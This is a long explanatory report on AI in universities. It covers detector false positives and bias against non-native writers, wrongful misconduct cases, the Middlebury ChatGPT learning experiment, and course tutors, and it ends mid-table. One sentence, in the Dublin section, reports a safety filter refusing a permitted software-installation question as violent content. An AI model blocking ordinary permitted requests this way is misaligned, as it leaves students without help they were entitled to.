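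Karr and colleagues present such flags as a risk to honest writers, but Jabarian and Imas would have counted them as successes. They made their AI passages by telling models to keep the substance and structure of a human text and change the language, and they scored a detector as correct if it flagged the result. The two sets of findings are compatible because detectors in both studies often recognised wording that came from an LLM. Such wording is little evidence of whether the person named on the work had the ideas, read the sources and built the argument. When Gemini wrote new abstracts from the full articles, Pangram flagged about 97% of them and GPTZero about 85%, although the research was still the scientists' own.

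How worrying the 38 to 80% range is depends on what counts as light rewriting. Karr and colleagues call it a stand-in for permitted editing, but their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make at least some changes, without limiting it to grammar. Detectors would presumably flag fewer students who had only corrected a few verbs, but the study did not test this. It also used published abstracts, which are shorter and more formal than most student essays.

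The labels are also proxies, because the researchers counted every original as human and every rewrite as AI without knowing how the originals were written. This matters for the recent originals, since Pangram flagged 15% of them as AI and GPTZero flagged 9%. Those flags could be errors, but it seems more likely that some of the scientists used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. The style of the field can't fully explain this difference, because Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

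Jabarian and Imas suggest that universities set a strict limit on false positives, so that writing with some AI help would be unlikely to be flagged, but the Notre Dame figures give this little support. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, it still flagged 80% of recent rewrites, down from 85%. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, concludes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify texts that mix human and AI writing. Karr and colleagues also found that rewriting software can defeat detectors almost completely, so an honest student who edits with AI may be more likely to be flagged than a student determined to cheat.

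Australian Catholic University's staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, lists unauthorised generative AI, paraphrasing tools and translation tools as forbidden. A correct flag on an essay polished with AI could therefore indicate a breach there, but it is not evidence of misconduct in a course that permits AI editing.

### What a flag means among 1,000 essays

Even under a complete ban, a false-positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flagged student has a 1% chance of being innocent. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay and AI wrote 10% of them. The detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and nine of the 900 human ones. Nine of the 99 flagged students are innocent, or about one in eleven. In general:

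chance that a flagged student is innocent = human essays flagged ÷ all essays flagged

The assumption that 10% of essays are AI-written has some support. Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, reported that 10% of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 contained more than 80% AI-written text (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). But that figure comes from Turnitin's own software, so it includes any errors the software makes. The table varies the share of AI essays and the false-positive rate, and still assumes that the detector catches 90% of AI essays. Each cell gives the chance that a flagged student is innocent.

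| False-positive rate | AI wrote 2% of essays | AI wrote 10% | AI wrote 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 35% | 9% | 3% |
| 5% | 73% | 33% | 11% |

A flag is weaker evidence of cheating when fewer students cheat. In a class where AI wrote only 2% of the essays, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work is wrong about more than a third of the students it flags. The detection rate matters less. If the detector in the first example caught only half of the AI essays, the chance that a flagged student was innocent would rise from 9% to 15%.

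The best products may already belong in the top row, but only a large test can show this, because a detector that makes no mistakes on 495 passages could still have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

The risk of a false flag grows with each essay a student submits. Over 30 essays, a student who never uses AI has a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, and a 3% chance if it wrongly flags 0.1%. These figures assume that errors are random. More likely, the same students are flagged repeatedly because their style resembles AI text, so fewer students would be falsely flagged but some would be flagged several times.

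The share of flagged students who followed the rules rises most in a course that allows AI editing. In the HEPI poll, 37% of students had used AI to enhance or edit their writing for some purpose. Suppose that, of the 1,000 essays, AI wrote 100, students wrote 300 themselves and polished them with AI as the rules allow, and 600 involved no AI. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about one of the 600 and, as before, 90 of the 100. If it also flags the polished essays at between 38% and 80%, the lowest and highest rates in the Notre Dame study, that adds between 114 and 240 students. Between 56% and 73% of the flagged students would then have followed the rules. The true share would be lower if most of the students who used AI for editing had only corrected their grammar, but a detector that was better at recognizing AI wording would not lower it.

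### Writers of English as a second language

A detector with a low average error rate can still be wrong much more often about some students. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If the detector in the first example above wrongly flagged 61% of honest students, 86% of the students it flagged would be innocent.

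Liang and colleagues put this down to perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which a language model finds easy to predict, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the average share flagged rose from 5 to 57%. (By then AI had reworded them, so some of those flags were arguably correct.)

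The study was small, and its TOEFL essays came from a single Chinese forum. Their writers differed from the American schoolchildren in age and writing task as well as first language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, yet the figures are still cited as if they applied to current software. Ndacyayisenga, Kidega and Can (2026), in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, report false-positive rates of 50 to 61% for non-native writers and under 5% for native ones. They attribute these rates to six experimental studies but elsewhere count only three such studies, so their review adds little to the original result.

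*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared non-native writers' academic manuscripts with versions corrected by native-speaking editors, rather than comparing different groups of writers. The 135,389 manuscripts came from an editing company where one of the researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0 to 100%. Editing lowered the rate for one detector from 17 to 8% and raised it for another from 20 to 27%. The detectors that flagged nearly every original also flagged nearly every edited version, which suggests that they flag academic prose in general and not specifically the English of non-native writers. Some detectors are clearly biased, but they differ too much to support that claim about AI detectors in general.

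Park and colleagues tested no commercial products. Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested three popular online tools on 72 abstracts and found that their errors disproportionately affected non-native authors and certain disciplines. Pratama inferred each author's language from the country of their institution, which is a rough guide. According to Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Turnitin has reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, its recommended minimum. Their own study ran a detector from 2019 on Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts in forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts elsewhere.

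A very low overall error rate limits how large any bias can be. If non-native writers produce a fifth of the human essays in a test and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of all the human essays, the rate for non-native writers can't be above 0.5%, even if every mistake falls on them. But this holds only if the test included such writers. Epoch AI's passages came from well-known authors, so they provide little evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag a first-year student writing in a third language.

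### Students who are accused

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Tania Broadley, the deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

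These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the 6,000 referrals concerned AI, at most about 600 concerned anything else. Since half of the confirmed breaches did not involve AI, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Another 1,500 cases were dismissed. Either more than half of the cases were still open or ended some other way, or the figures in the documents are too high, as Broadley says. The university won't disclose the number of false accusations, and it can't be worked out from the dismissals, since some students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI, and other students may have accepted a penalty they did not deserve.

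Broadley also said that the university immediately dismissed any case that rested on Turnitin's AI detector alone. Emails and documents obtained by ABC, the Australian broadcaster, indicate that staff regularly relied on it alone. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her, while her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. In another case, the detector attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI, and he sent in dozens of pages of evidence to show otherwise. Staff asked some students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

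Turnitin warns against using its AI score as the only basis for action against a student. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation of the work, which are more direct evidence of who did the thinking. But a student who didn't keep drafts has less evidence to offer, and it is unfair to treat missing drafts as proof of guilt if nobody had asked for them.

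An investigation is hard on students whatever its outcome. In *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*, Curtis and White (2026) asked 771 students at two Australian universities whether they had ever been investigated for any kind of misconduct, and 22 had. More than half of the 22 reported extremely severe anxiety during the process, and students whose first language was not English were over-represented. The group is very small and includes both students who had broken the rules and students who had not.

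Fear of an accusation affects many more people. In the HEPI poll, 42% of students said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. It was still the most common deterrent, though the question did not separate deserved accusations from false ones. Some of the written comments that Stephenson and Armstrong collected express worry about false accusations, but they do not show how common that worry is. One student who did not use AI for coursework described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" in case a detector flagged them.

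## An experiment at Middlebury College on learning with ChatGPT

Universities want students to write their own essays largely because the writing teaches them something. A randomised experiment can directly test whether students learn less when a chatbot helps, which is a separate question from whether they broke a rule. Contractor and Reyes (2026) ran such an experiment at Middlebury College, a small liberal arts college in Vermont, and report it in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. Students who could use ChatGPT while studying scored higher on a test taken without it, the opposite of what the two researchers had predicted.

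### The two sessions

In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates each spent an hour in a campus computer room. The recruitment materials described the project as "a study on learning" and did not mention AI. Students were randomly assigned to one of two rooms, and which room had access to AI was also random. Students put their phones away and sat behind privacy dividers, and two supervisors watched each room.

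Each student received one of three topics at random: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about their topic, and on average students got 30% of a short multiple-choice test right. They then had up to 35 minutes to study the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got an introductory text that takes about five minutes to read and could search the web. The AI group also had a ChatGPT account open on screen, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the experiment compares ChatGPT plus ordinary sources with ordinary sources alone. Afterwards, all the students answered five new multiple-choice questions without help.

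About a week later, 205 of them came back for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay on the same topic, again without AI, notes or the internet. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in between. Students earned $50 for attending both sessions, and lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays gave them some incentive to do well.

### The results

The table gives the average for the group without AI and the difference that access to AI made. The *p* in the last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if access had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *p* is below 0.05.

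| Outcome | Without AI | Difference with access | In SD | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided test, same day | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Unaided test, a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay written during study | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Unaided essay, a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 | 0.083 |

The gain fell by nearly half in percentage points but by only a quarter in standard deviations, because scores on the later, longer test were less spread out. The gain was small on both tests, at a little over a third of a question. The margin of error for the later test is about four percentage points either way, so the true effect could be anything from roughly zero to eight points.

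The essays that students wrote while studying are poor evidence of learning, because ChatGPT wrote some of them. The share of text that Pangram, one of the AI detectors tested in the studies above, classified as AI-written was 22 percentage points higher in the AI group. The later essays are better evidence, because no student had access to AI when writing them. An LLM and human graders with postgraduate degrees scored these essays separately, and the human graders did not know which group a student had been in.

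After studying, both groups rated their own knowledge about equally, so these ratings did not reveal the effect. A week later, students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their test score by 25.5 points. Those who'd had access guessed 3.0 points, close to the measured 3.9.

### Having access and using it

The 7.2 points are the effect of access, averaged over everyone in the AI group. But about three in ten of those students never typed anything into ChatGPT. If access makes no difference to people who don't use it, the whole gain must come from the roughly 69% who used AI because they had permission:

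effect of use = effect of access ÷ share who used AI because they had access = 7.2 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 10.4 points

If 31 of 100 students gained nothing and the other 69 gained 10.4 points each, the average gain would be 7.2 points. The same adjustment raises the 3.9 points a week later to about 5.5.

Comparing users with non-users directly would make ChatGPT look less useful than it was, because the non-users would probably have done well on any test. Their average score on the SAT, the American admissions test, was 1434, compared with 1348 for the students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations. Dividing the effect of access by the share of users avoids this problem, because that effect is measured by comparing everyone in one randomly formed group with everyone in the other.

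The 7.2 estimate is the relevant one for a university deciding whether to permit AI, since the university can't make students use it. The 10.4 estimate applies only to students who use AI when it is permitted and don't when it is prohibited. It can't be used to predict the effect of requiring AI use among students who wouldn't use it even when permitted.

The calculation also assumes that nobody in the other group used AI. Pangram classified 6.6% of that group's text as AI-written in the first session but 0.3% in the second, so the students' natural style probably doesn't explain the first figure. Perhaps a few students broke the rule, or copied from the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. If so, the share who used AI *because* they had access is lower than 69%, and the effect of using it is somewhat larger than 10.4 points.

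### ChatGPT as tutor and as writer

Contractor and Reyes explain the gain with a small economic model. A student divides effort between research, which means reading and searching, and writing. Both produce knowledge:

knowledge = (return to research × research effort) + (return to writing × writing effort)

The essay's quality depends on the effort spent writing it and on what the student knows. Students want both to learn and to have a good essay, but they find each extra unit of effort harder than the last.

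A student can use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking about a confusing paragraph instead of rereading it. The student then learns more from the same effort spent on research, and so has reason to put in more. A student can also have ChatGPT write the essay. The essay's quality then no longer depends on what the student knows, so the only reason left to study is the wish to learn, and the student puts less effort into both research and writing.

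This worked example uses arbitrary units. It sets every weight in the model to 1, as Contractor and Reyes do in their own illustration, and assumes that tutoring raises the return to research by half.

| Use of ChatGPT | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tutor only | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Writer only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tutor and writer | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 |

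With these numbers, a student who hands the essay over to AI learns less than one without AI, even with a good tutor. Tutoring would have to double the return to research to make up the loss. Students who care more about learning are less likely to hand the essay over, so incentives matter as well as the software. For example, Reyes said in the Addison Independent's *Research at Middlebury reveals nuanced story about AI use* (2026) that where almost everyone gets high grades, students have to stand out through activities outside class, and may use AI on their coursework to free up time.

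The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. Students with access said they spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching, which is less than two minutes each way out of 35. This shift also doesn't show whether students used ChatGPT as a tutor or as a writer, because in the model either use lowers the share of effort that goes into writing. In the analysis plan they registered before the experiment, Contractor and Reyes (2025) expected access to AI to lower scores on both tests and on the later essay. That makes it less likely that they found a gain because they were looking for one. But they designed the model to account for results they already had, so its agreement with the average gain is not a test of the model. A better test is whether students who used ChatGPT in different ways got different results.

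### Three types of user

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the users by what they had asked for. About 61% used it for explanations or for feedback on their own writing, which Contractor and Reyes call augmentation. Another 9% had it do the work for them, which they call automation, and 27% did both. The rest only chatted about other things. The table shows how many standard deviations each type of user scored above or below the group without AI.

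| Type of user | Number of students | Test, same day | Essay during study | Test, a week later | Unaided essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Automation | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |
| Mixed | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later, as one would expect if the quality came from ChatGPT and not from anything they had learned. The fall in their essay ratings is larger than chance would normally produce, even with so few students. But their later test score of −0.24 SD is compatible with a substantial loss or a substantial gain, because the margin of error with seven students is nearly 0.8 SD either way.

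Pangram classified 57% of the mixed users' text as AI-written, yet they did at least as well on every later measure as the students who mostly asked for explanations. Their results therefore don't fit a simple warning against AI writing. Perhaps the explanations they received made up for what they lost by writing less themselves, or perhaps they would have learned the material anyway.

The experiment can't show which of these possibilities is right, because access to ChatGPT was random but students chose how to use it. Automation and augmentation users differed before they opened ChatGPT. On the first test, taken before any studying, automation users got 43% right, compared with 27% for augmentation users. Five of the seven automation users were men, compared with about a quarter of the augmentation users. The estimates can't adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how tired or bored each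 student was that day or how much they wanted to learn about carbon capture.

The sorting of users into groups is also uncertain. In a draft from July 2026, Contractor and Reyes used an LLM to classify the conversations, and it put 32% of users in the automation group. These users scored 0.19 standard deviations above the group without AI on the later test.

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to different ways of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did this, some of them in schools. In four of the six, steering learners away from just collecting answers raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is a trial by Gallegos, who concludes that students gain more from guidance on how to use a course's AI assistant than from adopting it. The experiments support the distinction between tutor and writer better than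 the data from the seven automation users at Middlebury do, although two of the six found no clear benefit.

### Rule-breaking and shifting estimates

Students were supposed to take the same-day test unaided, but some looked things up, and more of them were in the AI group. Supervisors caught about 3% of students without AI access breaking the rules, and the rate was 5.6 percentage points higher among students with access. In the exit survey, 1% of students without access admitted breaking the rules, and the rate was 9.6 points higher among those with access.

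Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra rule-breaking accounts for 1.2 to 1.6 of the 7.2 points. They calculate this by multiplying the extra rule-breaking by the difference in scores between students who broke the rules and students who didn't. When they exclude the students whom supervisors caught, the gain falls from 0.28 to 0.24 SD. When they instead exclude those who confessed, it falls to 0.15 SD. Excluding both groups would probably lower it further.

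The 0.15 figure may not be right, though, because it leaves out students for something they did after the groups were formed. That undoes part of the randomisation and removes more people from one group than from the other. If the students who confessed were keener or better prepared than average, leaving them out makes the gain look too small.

The later test avoids this problem, because supervisors saw no rule-breaking and no student reported any. However, its gain falls just short of statistical significance, unlike the gain on the earlier test, which was partly contaminated by cheating.

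Successive drafts suggest that the later result is fragile. In March 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.25 SD on the same day and 0.27 SD a week later. In July, the gain on the later test was 5.1 points (*p* = 0.027), but by October it had shrunk to 3.9 points and was no longer significant, even though the drafts covered almost exactly the same students. All the estimates were positive, so the direction of the effect looks more dependable than its size.

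The study was small for measuring an effect of about 0.28 SD, its estimate of the same-day gain. When Contractor and Reyes registered the trial, they calculated that 200 students would be enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.40 SD. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably but finds one anyway, it tends to overestimate the effect's size. They also calculated an average effect of 0.19 SD across 14 other experiments, which may be a better estimate of the same-day gain.

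### Other students, newer models and longer courses

Middlebury students are not typical. Participants had an average SAT score of 1386, more than 300 points above the national average, and most students at the college already used AI for their coursework. In the July draft, the same-day gain was about 0.05 SD for the quarter of students with the lowest grades or SAT scores, and up to 0.40 SD for stronger students. Each quarter contains only around 50 people, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to assume the average gain would carry over to a less selective university.

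OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with much more capable models. In the economic model, a better chatbot has two opposing effects. Its clearer explanations make research more rewarding, but its better writing makes it more tempting to have it write the essay. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that an experiment with GPT-4o can't answer.

A week is also a short time, since students usually sit an exam weeks or months after studying the material, and they study it more than once. Rojas (2025) tested AI in a semester-long experiment in a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Use of AI in the classroom doesn't lead to higher grades* (2025). Students with structured access to AI had more positive views of it and gave the course higher ratings, but their exam scores were no higher. The setting differs from Middlebury's in too many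 ways for this result to count as a failed replication.

### Study time outside the laboratory

Both groups at Middlebury studied for about 33 minutes, and most students used the full 35. That was deliberate. Contractor and Reyes wanted to measure how much students learn in a given amount of time, and students in a computer room had little else to do anyway. At home they have plenty else to do, and many use AI precisely in order to finish sooner. What they learn in total depends on both parts:

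total learning = learning per hour × hours spent

The Middlebury figures allow a rough estimate of how much study time a student using ChatGPT could save before losing the benefit. Without AI, the average score rose from about 31% before studying to 56% straight afterwards, a gain of 26 points. Using ChatGPT added 10.4 points, for a total gain of about 36. If learning is proportional to time, a ChatGPT user would gain 26 points in about 71% of the time, so cutting study time by more than 29% would leave the student worse off than studying without AI. With the scores from a week later, the limit is about 22%. These estimates are crude, since the tests had different questions and students probably learn less in the last ten minutes of studying than in the first ten. But if they are roughly right, a fairly ordinary time saving could cancel the gain from using ChatGPT.

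Some evidence suggests that students do save this much. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving things around on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In placement tests, time on word problems fell by 12% without supervision but didn't fall with it, so the students had probably not just become quicker at word problems.

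Rismanchian and colleagues also looked at whether students remembered the material. On questions that the platform assigned at random in supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who previously had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain without chatbots. However, the study is not an experiment, and the records don't show who used AI. The estimated 25% fall is also imprecise and could be as small as 2% or as large as 44%.

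Evidence from university grades is less alarming. Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, studied the records of 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025. If students were getting high grades by letting AI do their thinking, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on essays and take-home problems. The researchers found only small effects, unlike the large rise in A grades at the Texas university described earlier, and suggest that teachers may have changed their courses in response. But grades don't measure how long the work took, and a student who gets the same B in half the time may have learned less or may have used the time saved to learn something else.

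Contractor and Reyes leave open whether widespread use of AI will raise learning overall, because that depends on what students do with the time they save. To find out, researchers would have to give some students access to AI for a whole course, let them decide how long to study, record the hours, and test everyone without AI at the end.

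## A physics tutor at Harvard and other chatbots built for a course

The Middlebury students used the standard version of ChatGPT, which would explain a concept or write a whole essay on request. A teacher who builds a course tutor can try to make it explain concepts but refuse to write essays. Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard University, built such a tutor in 2023, and his students learned more from a lesson with it than from a lesson in class. Other course tutors have been less effective, and in one large trial, access to a tutor lowered grades.

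### A lesson at home and a lesson in class

Kestin, Kelly Miller and three co-authors ran their experiment in autumn 2023 in Physical Sciences 2, a physics course for life-science students. They published it in 2025 as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, after preliminary results appeared in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). In the first week, one group of the 194 students went to class while the other worked through a parallel lesson at home with the tutor, and the next week they swapped. One lesson was on surface tension and the other on fluid flow, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. Students took a short test at the start and end of each session.

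This is a crossover design. Every student learned one topic each way, so the result can't come from stronger students ending up with the tutor. Differences between the topics cancel out too. Suppose the tutor adds *a* marks and the second week's test is *d* marks easier than the first:

tutor − class, for students with the tutor in week two = *a* + *d*

tutor − class, for students with the tutor in week one = *a* − *d*

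The average of the two is *a*. This works as long as the first week doesn't change how students learn in the second.

Students averaged 4.4 on the final test after the tutor and 3.6 after the class. The Harvard Gazette describes the learning gain as about double, which implies an average of around 2.8 before the lesson, a gain of 1.6 marks with the tutor and 0.8 in class. The doubling is a fragile figure because the class gain is so small. If the starting average had been 3.0, the tutor's gain would be 2.3 times as large, and if it had been 2.6, only 1.8 times. The difference of 0.8 marks doesn't depend on the starting point. (The headline's claim about engagement is looser still. Students reported significantly more of it, but the article gives no figure that doubled except learning.)

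Students with the tutor also took less time, so its advantage per minute must be larger than its advantage per lesson.

### How Kestin built the tutor

The tutor, PS2 Pal, runs on OpenAI's GPT inside a website that supplies prewritten instructions for each lesson. Kestin gave it the same activities the class worked on and the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

He also put the correct solutions in the chatbot's instructions. A chatbot that has to solve a physics problem itself can make an early mistake and then explain it convincingly. Comparing the student's step with a correct one is easier, so the student is less likely to learn something false.

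Kestin told the tutor to reveal only one step at a time, never the full solution, and to encourage students to try each step before seeing it. A student who pastes in a problem therefore doesn't immediately get a solution to copy. Trying a step also shows where the student's understanding breaks down, so the next explanation can address that point. In the economic model from the Middlebury study, this design tries to provide the tutor without the writer. A patient student could still get the full solution by collecting the steps one by one.

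The tutor's replies were at most a few sentences long. Kestin finds ChatGPT "long-winded", and a beginner can take in only a limited number of new ideas at once. Students could also set their own pace. Miller says in a class, students with a strong background are sometimes bored while others struggle to keep up.

### Design, model or pace

Kestin argues that his tutor succeeded where others had failed because he built good teaching practice into it. The reasons for each feature are sensible, but the experiment tested all the features together, along with the model, the privacy of a dorm room and students' freedom to work at their own pace. No group used plain ChatGPT on the same lessons. To separate the effect of the design from that of the model, researchers would need to compare at least four versions of the tutor, using an older and a newer model, each with and without Kestin's instructions.

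*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. The researchers randomly assigned students in the AI group to tutors that differed in their model and reasoning setting. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, even though the AI tutors had fairly light instructions. This suggests a good model may need less elaborate design than Kestin's tutor had. However, the researchers excluded sessions with low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs, so the result describes students who kept working.

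The Harvard class was a demanding comparison. Students there work on problems with their peers before the lecturer explains, and Miller calls the course "very, very well taught". But the study covered only two lessons of one course at one very selective university, with a test at the end of each lesson. Knowledge can fade quickly, as the smaller gain after a week at Middlebury suggests. Every student had learned one topic with the tutor and the other in class, so a test on both topics a month later could have shown whether the tutor's advantage lasted.

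Students also had little chance to skip the lesson, since the home sessions took place at set times with supervision over Zoom. When students can open a tutor whenever they like, they can also choose to do something else instead.

Kestin wants students to start a new topic with the tutor and then work on harder problems in class, not to replace classes with the tutor. The Harvard Gazette (2025) later presented the study in those terms. But the students took the test at the end of the tutor session, before any class discussion, so the experiment supports the claim that the tutor can introduce a topic well. It didn't measure whether the class that follows goes better.

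### Tutors with and without limits

The clearest test of chatbot design comes from a study of secondary-school pupils. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils maths practice with a standard chat interface, a tutor with safeguards, or no AI. The tutor withheld the answers and gave hints written by teachers. Both AI tools used GPT-4, so a difference between them is due to their design. The experiment ran over four 90-minute sessions at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

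| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with safeguards | 127% higher | About the same |

The 17% is relative, so a pupil who would have scored 60 scored about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the standard chatbot as a "crutch". In this experiment, limiting the tutor's answers removed most of the harm. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the tutor solved far more practice problems than those who practised alone, but did no better on the test. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils with AI were overly optimistic about their learning.

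University students in another experiment did better when their access to an AI tutor wasn't limited. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke assigned 334 students to a textbook alone, a textbook with a tutor available throughout, or a textbook with a tutor available only after some independent reading. The two tutor groups together scored 0.23 SD higher than the textbook-only group, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. If the tutor groups were equal in size, students with unrestricted access scored about 0.34 SD above the textbook-only group, and those who had to wait scored about 0.13 SD above it.

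The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The tutor in the Turkish experiment withheld answers, whereas this restriction limited access to the tutor itself, including its help with confusing paragraphs. The university students were also reading for a test, so they had no problem set for the tutor to solve for them. Limits probably matter most when students can have the tutor do the exercises they are meant to learn from.

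A teacher can also advise students on how to use a chatbot without changing the software. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, built an econometrics assistant for a Chilean university from ten semesters of course materials. Before the midterm, a random third of the students got emails encouraging them to use it. Their use rose by 11 percentage points, but their marks rose by only 0.05 SD, well within the margin of error. Before the final, a new random half got emails with advice on asking for step-by-step reasoning, generating practice questions and checking answers. This group scored 0.22 SD higher than the other half, and the gain was concentrated in open questions.

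The final-exam result is good evidence that the emails helped. Gallegos also concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but the evidence for that is weaker. The effects in the two trials differ by 0.17 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.3 SD. The second set of emails also raised use of the assistant by 11 points, so some of the gain could come from students using it more.

### A film-engineering assistant in Dublin

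Most course chatbots never go through a randomised experiment. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (O'Regan and Kokaram, 2026) describes a chatbot that Trinity College Dublin gave to all 43 students on a master's course in motion picture engineering in spring 2025. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the course's slides, scripts and lecture transcripts for passages related to a question and passes them to the LLM. The LLM then answers from those passages and cites the slide or page. Its instructions were to guide students step by step and ask follow-up questions. Some problems were hard to foresee. For example, the course uses a program called Nuke, and the safety filter treated the question "How do I install Nuke" as violent content.

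Students took three supervised exams, all with their own notes. They averaged 53.5% on the first, before the assistant launched; 52.5% on the second, when they could use it; and 52.3% on the third, when they couldn't. None of the differences was statistically significant. O'Regan and Kokaram take this as evidence that a well-designed open-book exam stays valid when students have the assistant.

The averages can't show that the assistant had no effect on learning. Everyone had access, so nobody knows how the class would have done on the third exam without it. If that exam was four points harder than the first and the assistant raised scores by three, the averages would look much as they do. The second exam's average is even more difficult to interpret because the questions were written with the assistant in mind.

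The sample of 43 students is also small. If marks on the two exams have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error for the average change is about 0.3 SD, so a gain like the one at Middlebury could go undetected. Randomly splitting the class into two groups would have provided a comparison but doubled the margin to 0.6 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, an experiment with a single test needs nearly 400 students in each group.

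Students asked the assistant 1,889 questions in seven weeks, 564 of them during the second exam, so they did not use it mainly for steady study. They rated its benefit at 4.2 out of 5 but were lukewarm about preferring it to a human tutor.

At the Technical University of Denmark, a chatbot plays a pharmaceutical company in a mock audit. Caccavale, Gargalo and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in Teaching and Learning* that they built it because three teachers could not play the part for more than about 120 students. It draws its replies from answers that teachers gave in earlier years. Groups could choose the chatbot or a teacher, and only 12 of 44 chose the chatbot in its first two spring terms. Any difference in results between the two sets of groups would therefore be weak evidence of the chatbot's effect. Some students chose it because questioning a teacher made them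 nervous.

### Two large trials with opposite results

Two randomised trials from 2026 are large enough to provide stronger evidence. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors at a large public university in the United States. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues had instructors design AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Two of the second trial's researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also run the Turkish experiment.

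| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 2,379 | 7,200 |
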